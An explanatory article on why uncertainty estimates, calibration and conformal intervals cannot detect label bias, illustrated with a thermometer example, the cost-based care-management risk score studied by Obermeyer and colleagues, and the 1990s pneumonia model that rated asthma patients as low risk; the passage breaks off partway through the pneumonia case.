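# Errors that uncertainty estimates cannot flag: lessons from risk scores, clinical algorithms and credit models

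## What an uncertainty estimate measures and which errors it leaves out

An uncertainty estimate is any number a prediction system gives to show how uncertain a prediction is: a probability, an interval around a forecast, or the spread among repeated or alternative models. Hospitals, courts, lenders and benefit offices use prediction systems to rank patients, defendants, borrowers and claimants. An uncertainty estimate should help their staff identify doubtful cases that need a closer look, and it often does. If a model has seen few similar cases, or if similar cases ended differently, a good estimate shows high uncertainty. It is much less useful when the data behind the model are consistently biased in the same direction, because the model then reproduces the bias with high confidence. Several deployed systems did this for years, until someone compared their output with evidence from another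 source. Most of the older systems gave only a score, with no uncertainty estimate, and whether adding one would have revealed the error depends on what such estimates measure.

### Targets, recorded labels and kinds of error

The target is what the user wants to know, such as how ill a patient is. The recorded label is the outcome in the data, which developers use to train and test a model. When nobody has measured the target directly, the label serves as a proxy for it. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write the target as Y* and the proxy as Y, and give several examples of proxies: re-arrest for recidivism, loan default for creditworthiness, a supervisor's review for job performance, and the cost of care for medical need. Label bias is a systematic gap between the label and the target. A related problem is selective labels, where outcomes exist only for the cases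 that an earlier decision let through. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would reoffend on bail only if a judge grants bail.

The distinction between systematic and random error comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the field's international guides, defines systematic error as the part of an error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. Random error varies unpredictably around an average that metrologists generally take to be zero, so averaging many readings shrinks it. Averaging doesn't reduce systematic error, which a user can correct only after discovering it.

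A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies of the recorded label. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads eye scans. If the model is well calibrated, eight in ten of the scans it rates as 80% likely to show disease do show it. Calibration is checked against the labels in the evaluation data, which are treated as correct. The same is true of AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case with the outcome above a randomly chosen case without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

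Statisticians usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, as when patients with identical records have different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, which in practice mostly means limited data. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y|x), the variance of the outcome among cases with the same inputs x, and epistemic uncertainty as all the uncertainty that remains. Under that definition, label bias is a form of epistemic uncertainty. The common methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty capture only part of it.

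### How the common methods produce their numbers

A classical prediction interval starts from residuals, the gaps between a fitted model's predictions and the recorded outcomes. For linear regression it has the form

prediction ± t · s · √(1 + h)

where s is the typical size of a residual, t is a multiplier of about 2 for 95% confidence, and h reflects how poorly the data pin down the model's coefficients for this kind of case. As records accumulate, h falls towards zero and the interval settles at a width that chance alone accounts for.

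An ensemble consists of several models trained for the same task, and the spread of their predictions serves as the uncertainty estimate. In bagging, each model is trained on a random resample of the same records. In a deep ensemble, every neural network is trained on the identical dataset, and only random elements of training, such as the starting weights, differ. Deep ensembles therefore miss some of the uncertainty that comes from which dataset was drawn. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that the randomness of training appears to be the larger component of the uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained models on 20 simulated datasets with 10 random starts each, and found that the spread of an ordinary ten-member ensemble was smaller than the variation across all of those models. This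 dispute hardly matters for label bias, because the members of either kind of ensemble learn from the same labels, so biased labels skew all their predictions in the same direction and the members still agree.

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval with a guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the simplest version, which fits a model on half the data and uses the other half as a calibration set. It sorts the calibration residuals by absolute size, from smallest to largest, and picks the one at position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, where α is the error rate and m is the number of calibration cases. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, that is the 90th. The interval for a new case extends by the size of that residual on either side of the model's prediction.

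### A thermometer that reads low

Suppose a patient's temperature is exactly 38.0 °C, and a thermometer reads 0.8 degrees low with a random scatter (standard deviation) of 0.2. A nurse takes n readings and averages them. The 95% interval for the average extends

1.96 × 0.2 / √n

on either side. For 100 readings that is about 0.04, so the nurse reports a temperature between 37.16 and 37.24. For 10,000 readings it is 0.004. The error of 0.8 is the same throughout. With 100 readings the true temperature lies about 20 half-widths outside the interval, and with 10,000 it lies about 200 outside, so extra data make the report more misleading. Even a single reading, with its honest-looking margin of 0.39, takes in the true value only about 2% of the time.

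The arithmetic is correct, and so is the interval for what this thermometer shows on average. Resampling the 100 readings, as bagging does, gives averages that differ by a few hundredths of a degree. A conformal interval for the next reading would extend about 0.33 degrees either side of 37.2, and nine in ten further readings would fall inside it.

Testing the thermometer in ice water would reveal the fault, because it would read −0.8 instead of 0. The ice bath is an independent measure, meaning evidence about the target that did not come from the process that produced the recorded label. One such reading is more useful here than any number of further readings from the patient.

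### What a perfect learner converges to

In most prediction problems the offset differs from case to case. Write the recorded label as

Y = Y* + b(X) + ε

where b(X) is the label bias for a case with inputs X, and ε is noise that averages zero for every X. A flexible learner that minimises squared error on unlimited data converges to the average label among cases with the same inputs:

f(X) = E[Y|X] = E[Y*|X] + b(X)

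Measured against Y, this learner is beyond reproach. Among the cases it scores at 0.3, the recorded labels average 0.3, and the calibration plot lies on the diagonal. Measured against Y*, its average error is b(X). With finite data, and a learner that has no other bias, the expected squared error against the target for a new case is

Var(Y*|x) + Var(f̂(x)) + b(x)²

where f̂ is the model fitted to the data at hand. An interval built from residuals covers the first term (together with the label noise) and the second, which more data drive to zero. It contains nothing that corresponds to the third, because the residuals come from labels that already include b(x).

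For yes-or-no outcomes Gruber and colleagues derive a version that holds some surprise:

P(Y = 1|x) = P(Y* = 1|x) + P(false 1|x) − P(false 0|x)

The two kinds of mistake cancel only if they are equally common at every x, and purely random slips do not meet that condition. Suppose 2% of patients have a disease and clerks flip 5% of all entries at random, whether the patient is sick or healthy. Because there are far more healthy patients to mislabel than sick ones, the recorded rate is 6.8%. Errors that are random for each record therefore produce a systematic error in the rate, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of that wrong rate more precise.

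Label bias differs in this respect from a model that fits its data badly. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on a simulated curve that swings quickly in a region with almost no noise, and the networks smoothed over the swings. The ensemble's spread wrongly stayed low there, but the estimate of chance variation rose because the residuals were large. The bad fit was therefore detectable, although it was counted as chance variation. The paper recommends treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, through held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out data will reveal the smoothing but not b(X), because the held-out labels contain b(X) too.

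### Two worlds with the same records

A more general argument applies to every method, including those not yet invented. In two hypothetical worlds, 8% of a large group of adults have a diabetes diagnosis on file. In world A, doctors have found every case, so 8% of the group have diabetes. In world B, 10% have diabetes and doctors have missed a fifth of the cases, but the records are the same as in world A. Inputs and labels therefore have the same joint distribution in both worlds, and only Y*, true diabetes status, differs.

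An uncertainty estimate is a function of the records, possibly with some random numbers added. The records have the same distribution in worlds A and B, so the estimates do too. If the system reports 8% with a margin of half a point, it reports this in both worlds, but it is right about the disease in A and two points off in B. A larger ensemble or a more sophisticated interval has the same limitation, because it is also a function of those records.

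The argument shows that the uncertainty estimates are the same in both worlds, but not that they are small. A recording process can be noisy as well as biased, and the resulting wide interval may make a user cautious for the wrong reason. The argument also no longer holds once the data include something that differs between the worlds. For example, blood-sugar tests on a few hundred people without a diagnosis would distinguish world A from world B.

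### What the conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction deserves separate treatment because it comes with a theorem, and a theorem can sound like an answer to the two worlds. The theorem reads

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

for a new case, where C(X) is the interval. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that it holds for any model, even a very poor one, and for small samples. It requires exchangeability, which *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same under every reordering of the cases. The reason is short. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, its residual is equally likely to take any place in the sorted list, so it falls at or below the chosen position with probability at least 1 − α.

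The Y in the theorem is the recorded label. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) states that when labels only approximate the truth, coverage holds for the noisy labels but does not extend to the true ones. In the thermometer example, the 90% interval around 37.2 contains future readings at the stated rate but never contains 38.0.

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), however, argue in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* that users need not worry much about label noise in practice. Noise usually scatters the labels, which enlarges the residuals and widens the intervals. In one test, they calibrated an image classifier on labels from single annotators, which differed from the majority label of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of images. Prediction sets built for 90% coverage contained the majority label about 93% of the time.

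This reassurance does not extend to every kind of noise. In the paper's own simulations, coverage fell below target when the noise pushed all labels upward, when it pulled them towards the average, and when it relabelled members of the rarest class as members of the most common one. The paper warns only about "pathological" noise, yet it describes the rare-to-common pattern as not uncommon in medicine, where an annotator may mark an abnormal case as normal. Coverage did hold when the model was trained on clean labels and only the calibration labels were biased upward, but a developer with a clean training set would be unlikely to have biased calibration labels.

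Conformal prediction can be corrected for some known kinds of label noise. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) recovers the correct threshold without clean data, provided that the noise level is known and that, given the true label, the noise does not depend on the inputs. Label bias often breaks the second condition, as when doctors miss more cases among patients without insurance. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) covers predictions of how large an error is. If recorded upper bounds on the error fall below the true error with probability at most β, the conformal bound fails with probability at most α + β. Conformal prediction supplies α, but β must be established separately.

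### Widening the interval to include bias

A statistician can, however, add a term for bias to an uncertainty estimate, as metrologists routinely do. The University of Tartu's *Estimation of measurement uncertainty in chemical analysis*, a course for laboratory chemists, treats a pipette's calibration error in the same way as the scatter between repeated uses, including each in the sum as a standard uncertainty.

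In the thermometer example, suppose the maker's certificate gives a standard uncertainty of 0.5 degrees for the offset. The average of 100 readings has a standard uncertainty of 0.02, so the combined uncertainty is √(0.02² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.5, and the 95% interval becomes 37.2 ± 0.98, which now contains 38.0. If the certificate had given 0.1, the interval would be 37.2 ± 0.20 and would still exclude 38.0. The 100 readings are equally compatible with either certificate. So the objection is correct, and the added width is only as reliable as the outside information it is based on.

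*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) addresses label bias by treating the true outcome as unobserved and modeling how it produces the recorded one. Its main example is diabetes in the United States, where by one estimate 29% of diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, against 16% of those with insurance. If 10% of each group had the disease, the records would show rates of 7.1% and 8.4%, and a model that learned those records perfectly would rate the uninsured as healthier. In the paper's model, people are diagnosed once the severity of their disease passes a threshold, which is higher for those without insurance. The model's risk predictions closely matched those of a regression trained on the true outcomes, which came from blood-sugar measurements in the survey data. An ordinary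 regression trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk.

The result depended on the thresholds, which Mikhaeil and colleagues acknowledge nobody could have inferred from the diagnoses. They set them using public-health studies of undiagnosed diabetes. Their second example, a simulation in which arrests stand in for crime, tests the method without such outside evidence. The model did well when its prior assumptions centred on the true values, which the researchers knew because they had built the simulation. When the assumptions centred on wrong values, accuracy fell and the errors again varied with neighbourhood policing. The researchers regard the true crime rate as inaccessible, and advise treating such quantities as unknown and testing a range of values.

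One way to act on that advice is to compute bounds. In the group with 8% diagnosed, if no diagnosis is false and doctors miss at most 30% of cases, the true rate lies between 8% and 11.4%. That range includes both world A and world B, and collecting more records does not narrow it. Without the limit on missed cases, the upper bound is 100%. Sensitivity analysis reverses the calculation to find how large the bias must be to change a decision. If a clinic screens groups whose rate reaches 10%, doctors would have to miss at least a fifth of all cases for this group to qualify, and a physician can judge whether that is plausible.

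Outside data can replace part of the assumption. In *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026) study disaster damage, where reported losses vary with a county's capacity to collect data. They first estimate an event's severity from measurements that the reporting process did not affect, such as sensor readings. (The paper calls these measurements proxies, the reverse of the usual sense.) They then compare reported losses between places with similar severity but apparently different reporting, and use the average difference to estimate the bias. The method still assumes that the sensors don't share the fault in the reports. The fit alone also cannot show which group of places reports correctly, and in the simulations the researchers assume that the bias is never negative.

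### Which errors leave a trace

Many faults that an uncertainty estimate misses are still easy to find by other means. In an example from Rudner and Toner, a self-driving car trained in San Francisco may be overconfident in a Boston winter, but comparing the new images with the training images will reveal the snow. Finding other faults requires new outcome data, which often come from external validation, a test of a finished model on data from a place or period its developers did not use.

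| Fault | Interval or ensemble | Calibration plot on recorded labels | What reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few similar cases in the training data | Usually widens | May look sound overall | The uncertainty estimate itself |
| Model fits the labels badly | Interval may widen; ensemble spread can stay small | Shows a gap if someone plots the affected cases separately | Held-out recorded labels |
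| New kinds of input after deployment | Sometimes widens | Shows nothing until outcomes arrive | A shift detector that compares new inputs with old |
| Same inputs now lead to different recorded outcomes | No change | Shows a gap once fresh labels arrive | Fresh labels or external validation |
| Selective labels | No change | Looks sound for the cases let through | Outcomes for cases like those held back |
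| Label bias | No change | Looks sound, on fresh labels as well | An independent measure of the target |

Only label bias and selective labels are invisible in principle to someone who holds nothing but the recorded cases. For selective labels, Gruber and colleagues give the size of the distortion. A model trained on complete records learns the true distribution of outcomes multiplied by

P(recorded|y, x) / P(recorded|x)

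This ratio equals 1 when, among cases with the same inputs, the decision to let a case through is unrelated to the outcome. A judge who responds to something in the courtroom that the database doesn't record will push the ratio away from 1. The remedy is to let through some cases that the rule would have stopped and record what happens.

Detecting label bias requires measuring the target itself, for example through a random audit, which thoroughly checks randomly chosen cases, including those the system was sure about. If a hospital starts requiring a specialist's confirmation before it records a diagnosis, the recorded rate drops within weeks and routine monitoring detects the change. Routine monitoring can miss a bias that was present from the first training record, because it causes no such drop.

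## The care-management score that predicted cost instead of illness

During the 2010s many American health systems used a commercial risk score to find the patients with the greatest health needs and give them extra care. The developers had trained the score to predict medical spending, which is a biased measure of those needs. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared the score with patients' health records at a large academic hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The study, published in Science, did not name the product. That same month, New York regulators identified it as Impact Pro, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, sold it.

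### What the score was for

"High-risk care management" programmes give patients with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive and limited. Ideally, a health system would give them to the patients the programme would help most, but that requires estimating its effect on each person. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and buy tools meant to predict need. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

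The score used a year of insurance claims data: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnosis and procedure codes, medications and detailed costs. The developers left race out. The target was the patient's need for care, and the recorded label was a proxy for it, the patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for consideration by the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent background information to their primary care doctors and asked them to consider enrolment.

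The researchers studied primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 who were covered by contracts that gave the hospital a financial stake in the cost of their care. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White and reported no other race or ethnicity. Many patients appeared in more than one year, so the data covered 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of coverage could not explain the results.

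### Why the ordinary checks passed

A common test of a score across groups is whether people with the same score have the same average outcome. In symbols, the test asks whether

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

where R is the score and Y is the outcome. With spending as Y, the score did well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. These gaps are only 3% and 4%, and an auditor who looked for bias in them would have found little at any level of the score.

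Black patients had nearly 60% more active chronic conditions than White patients, with an average of 1.90 against 1.20, but the health system spent only 12% more on them, at $8,442 a year against $7,540. Their average score was at the 52nd percentile, against the 50th for White patients. Someone who saw only the average scores and costs might also be reassured, and conclude that the score gave Black patients slightly more priority.

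External validation would not have exposed the error if it also used cost as the label. In the industry's own comparison of the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, the Society of Actuaries measured accuracy by how well the algorithms predicted cost.

### Checking the score against illness

The score had passed this comparison for spending, but it failed when Obermeyer and his co-authors repeated the comparison with health as the outcome. They linked each score to the patient's electronic health record for the year the score was meant to predict, including diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital's automatic rule began to apply, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

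At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe illness, with higher blood pressure, higher blood sugar, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The study used earlier clinical research to convert these two differences into mortality differences of 7.6% and 30%.

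The programme itself could have distorted the comparison. If it made high-scoring patients healthier, their records would understate how ill they would have been without it. The researchers ran several experiments to test for this and ruled out a large effect.

The count of chronic conditions is only partly independent of spending. A doctor has to see a patient before recording a condition, so the barriers that reduce spending can also hide illness, as they do for uninsured people with undiagnosed diabetes. If doctors missed more conditions among Black patients, the true gap at equal scores was larger than the 4.8 against 3.8 recorded conditions. Blood pressure and blood tests are better measures because the readings don't depend on billing, although only patients who came in to be measured have them. Because the diagnoses agree with several separate laboratory measures, a fault in any one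 measure is unlikely to explain the result.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that this model would have passed a conventional validity evaluation, since cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of the use of care. That is true if the evaluation compares scores with use of care. But the check that exposed the bias was also fairly conventional. It compared scores with later outcomes, as any validation does, and the important change was the choice of outcome.

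### How an accurate forecast of spending misjudged illness

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients had $1,801 less in medical spending per year than White patients. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers controlled for the specific illnesses instead of the number of conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

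An accurate prediction of spending can be a biased measure of illness. Suppose, as a simplification, that each chronic condition adds $3,000 a year to a patient's spending, and that Black patients cost $1,800 a year less than White patients at every level of illness. A White patient with four conditions costs $12,000, but a Black patient would need 4.6 conditions to cost the same. A perfect forecast of spending gives these two patients the same score, although the Black patient is sicker. Improving the forecast cannot remove this bias, because the bias does not come from forecasting error.

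Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this either. The inputs included the previous year's costs and procedures, which already reflected the lower spending, so a model could reproduce it in its predictions.

The study proposes two broad explanations for the spending gap. Even with insurance, poorer patients face obstacles to care such as transport, childcare and demands at work, and race is correlated with income in the United States. Race can also affect care more directly, through discrimination, doctors' perceptions of Black patients or lower trust in the health system. The study cites a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Its own data are much stronger evidence of the gap than of its causes.

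To measure how the bias affected access to the programme, the researchers simulated a selection without it. They compared White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it, and replaced the White patient with the Black patient whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

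The second figure is best read as a measure of the disparity. The swaps used the conditions patients actually had in the year being predicted, which no score can know in advance, so a better-designed score would probably change the selection less than the swaps did.

### What an uncertainty estimate would have shown

The hospital's rules used only the percentile of the score. A prediction interval around each patient's expected spending would have been wide, because one unexpected admission can multiply a year's costs. A wide interval might have made doctors more careful with individual patients, but it would have reflected uncertainty about next year's spending. It would not have shown that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

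An ensemble of models trained on spending would have been similarly unhelpful. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) used synthetic records that Obermeyer's team had released in place of the confidential originals. They considered all linear models that predicted spending almost as well as the best one, and found that slightly more than 2% of patients could be selected as high-risk by one model but not by another. A hospital that looked only at this figure would have thought the choice of model unimportant.

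The share rose to nearly 5% when the researchers combined predictions of three labels (total spending, avoidable spending and chronic conditions) and varied the weight on each. An ensemble whose members had learned different labels would therefore have given a modest warning, but the disagreement alone would not have shown which label was closest to need. A hospital would also have needed data on chronic conditions to build such an ensemble, and it could have used those data to compare Black and White patients directly.

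A calibration plot of spending would have looked sound, as the cost comparison had already shown. Separate plots of illness for Black and White patients would have revealed the problem at once. Without that separation, even an illness plot can mislead, as *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows with the same synthetic data. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions by fitting a rising curve on part of the data. In the 30% of the data they kept for the audit, the average was 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed. The averages matched closely because they had fitted the curve to illness.

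Dividing patients into five groups with similar medical histories revealed the errors. In the sickest group, which made up a third of the patient-years, the predictions were too low by 0.78 conditions. In the four healthier groups, they were too high by between 0.19 and 0.72. A second grouping isolated the 3% of patient-years with the most previous conditions and kidney disease, where the prediction averaged 4.3 conditions and the actual number was 7.7.

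This finer division separates two sources of the racial gap. Black patients were more likely to be in the sickest group, which contained 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of White ones, so an error that affected both races affected them more. But within that group, the score still underestimated the number of conditions by 0.61 more for Black patients than for White patients. Correcting the average in each group would fix only the first problem. The researchers also trained a new model on spending and found that it overestimated the number of conditions by 0.73 more for women than for men, a bias that a comparison by race alone would have missed. The records are synthetic, so the sizes of these gaps may differ among real patients. Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge that their audit works here only because the data include a better outcome than cost.

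### Retraining on three labels

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the label by training three new models in the same way, each without race as an input. One predicted total spending, another predicted avoidable spending (the cost of emergency visits and hospitalisations), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions active during the year. They trained the models on two thirds of the data and then, in the remaining third, examined the patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk.

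| Label used for training | Share of all spending in the top group | Share of all avoidable spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding the outcome it was trained to predict, but the differences were at most 4.4 percentage points. The Black share of the top group varied much more, from 14.1% to 26.7%. A developer who compared the three models only on predictive performance might have seen little reason to prefer one label and could easily have chosen the most convenient one.

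The developers had good reasons to predict cost. Insurers record it for every patient in a standard form, whereas health has many dimensions and no single agreed measure. Care-management programmes exist partly to save money, and patients with high future costs seem to offer the largest savings. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had built similar models, so the manufacturer was also following general practice.

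"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" accepts that predicting total cost was reasonable on its face, but argues that care management does not reduce every kind of spending. It increases some costs, such as primary care and home health assistance, and saves money mainly by preventing the crises that send patients to hospital. Avoidable spending is therefore closer to the programme's financial aim than total spending is. The model trained on total spending captured 18.7% of avoidable spending in its top group, almost no better than the 18.2% captured by the model trained on chronic conditions. The model trained on avoidable spending captured 21.5%. The case for predicting total cost is strongest when the user needs to forecast a budget, because total spending is then the actual target.

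The case for the health label rests on the diagnoses and laboratory results, which show that the cost score passed over sicker people. A larger share of Black patients does not by itself prove that a label is better. The health label can still miss undiagnosed illness. Modenesi and his co-authors found no detectable racial gap within any of their groups for a model trained on chronic conditions. But they measured its errors against the same recorded conditions, so their result cannot rule out this problem.

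Users can also combine labels. Watson-Daniels and colleagues searched for the mixture of the three predictions that put the most Black patients in the top group. The resulting mixture gave 95% of the weight to chronic conditions and 5% to total spending, and it still captured a reasonable share of both outcomes.

### How much doctors corrected

Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions and could have noticed that some of their Black patients were sicker than the score implied. The hospital enrolled patients in 1.3% of patient-years, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. To estimate the effect of the doctors' judgement, the researchers simulated choosing patients at random within each score percentile, at that percentile's actual enrolment rate. The simulated group was 18.3% Black. The doctors' apparent correction was therefore less than one percentage point, and it was not distinguishable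 from chance in the study's own test (P = 0.83).

Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the Black share of enrollees to 26.9%. Enrolling the same number of people by predicted conditions alone, without the commercial score, would have raised it to 29.2%. This second group would have had 7.6% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.3% for the patients actually enrolled.

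These simulations cannot fully isolate the doctors' judgement. Enrolment also depended on administrative factors, such as a patient's practice and whether the patient lived in a nursing home, and the simulations leave some of these out. The score also limited what doctors could correct, because the hospital prompted them to consider only patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

### What made the audit possible

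Companies usually keep commercial algorithms secret, so outside researchers have to infer how the algorithms work from their output. In this case, the hospital's data included the scores, the inputs, the outcome the developers had chosen to predict, and a detailed record of each patient's later health. The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis, and no confidentiality agreement restricted what they could publish.

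Finding the bias required each patient's score, race, and a measure of health that did not come from billing. Anyone with those data could have compared illness across racial groups at equal scores without knowing how the model worked. To explain the bias, the researchers also had to know that the model's label was spending and then compare spending between equally ill patients of different races. Without that comparison, they could still have shown that the score was unfair, but they would have had less reason to propose a new label as the remedy.

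The approach depends on someone choosing the right groups to compare. Race was an obvious choice in American health care, and the hospital recorded it. In written testimony to the United States Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) argues that the same bias affects poorer, rural and less-educated patients, and anyone else who gets less care than they need. A hospital that doesn't record income or education could not check for bias against poorer or less-educated patients in the same way.

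### What the manufacturer and the industry did

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it privately repeated the analysis on its national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The replication matters because the original study covered a single hospital, and the retraining is good evidence that the label caused most of the bias.

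On 25 October 2019, the day after the study appeared online, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth Group's chief executive, telling the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied publicly that the researchers had found its cost model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", as Government Technology reported. This was accurate, but it did not address the complaint that hospitals used predicted cost to decide who needed care.

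In a statement quoted by Healthcare Finance News, Optum also called the researchers' conclusions misleading, saying it intended the cost model to be only one of many pieces of information used to select patients. It is fair to place some of the responsibility on the hospital, which had set up an automatic rule at the 97th percentile. But Optum's argument is less persuasive as a defence of the wider system, because the doctors' additional information made so little difference.

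Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that eight of the largest American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment. Milliman (2020), a competing actuarial firm, later published a test of two of its own risk models for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. It used the study's definition of bias and found no sign of bias in either model. The result is encouraging for models based on diagnoses, as both of these were, but it comes from the vendor and covers only the Medicare population.

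Researchers have since developed ways to compare labels before building a full model. In 2025 *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presented a method called AEquity and tested it on the study's three candidate labels. The method could identify the label that produced the least bias from a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. A developer could run a check that small at the start of a project, though it would help only if the data contained a label better than cost.

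Better methods have not removed cost labels from the market. In February 2024, Obermeyer testified to the Senate that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use, and that developers often sold predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He gave no product names or numbers, so the scale of the problem is uncertain. The research from 2025 and 2026 does not resolve this uncertainty, because AEquity's developers and Modenesi's team analysed existing data instead of surveying what hospitals use.

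Obermeyer proposed that public insurance programmes use their buying power to make developers state exactly what an algorithm predicts. The programmes would also test the algorithm's accuracy on independent data, overall and within protected groups. He disclosed that he had co-founded Dandelion Health, a company that runs such tests as a free public service. Under these rules, vendors could still sell a cost model, but they would have to call its output a prediction of cost.

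## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, hoping to identify those whom doctors could safely treat at home. The most accurate was a neural network, but the team decided not to deploy it because a simpler model had learned from the same kind of records that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, and these patients had probably survived because hospitals treated them so intensively. Unlike the care-management score, which went wrong because it used spending as a proxy for illness, the pneumonia models predicted death, which hospitals record reliably. But the records showed deaths after hospital treatment, and the researchers needed to know what would happen to patients treated at home.

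### The choice between hospital and home

*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports that hospital care for a pneumonia patient cost 18 to 28 times as much as outpatient care. Patients with mild cases are also usually more comfortable at home. The project's main study, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. The researchers trained eight models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died. The eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

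*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports a much larger difference on another dataset. The neural network reached an AUROC of 0.86, while logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted risk factors, reached 0.77. These figures match the 2005 study, which covered 2,287 patients and predicted "dire outcomes", including intensive care and severe complications as well as death. The comparison overstates the network's advantage, since logistic regression had scored 0.83 when trained on 800 patients and fell to 0.77 with the full 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables. On the 14,199 patients, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

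### How treatment reversed the risk

All 14,199 patients had been in hospital, so any model trained on their records predicted the risk of death in hospital. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995). To use such a model for admissions, they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home.

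That assumption fails for asthma. According to Caruana and his co-authors, pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which reduced their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. A model trained on these outcomes learns to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The invented figures below show why this matters by comparing two groups of patients who differ only in whether they have asthma.

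| Patients (invented figures) | Deaths under current hospital care | Deaths if treated at home | Deaths that hospital care prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 3% | 15% | 12 per 100 |
| Without asthma | 5% | 8% | 3 per 100 |

An accurate model trained on hospital records puts the risk of death at 3% for patients with asthma and 5% for the others. If the hospital sends home everyone rated below 4%, it sends home the patients with asthma, and 12 more of every 100 of them die. Sending home the other group instead would have caused three extra deaths per 100.

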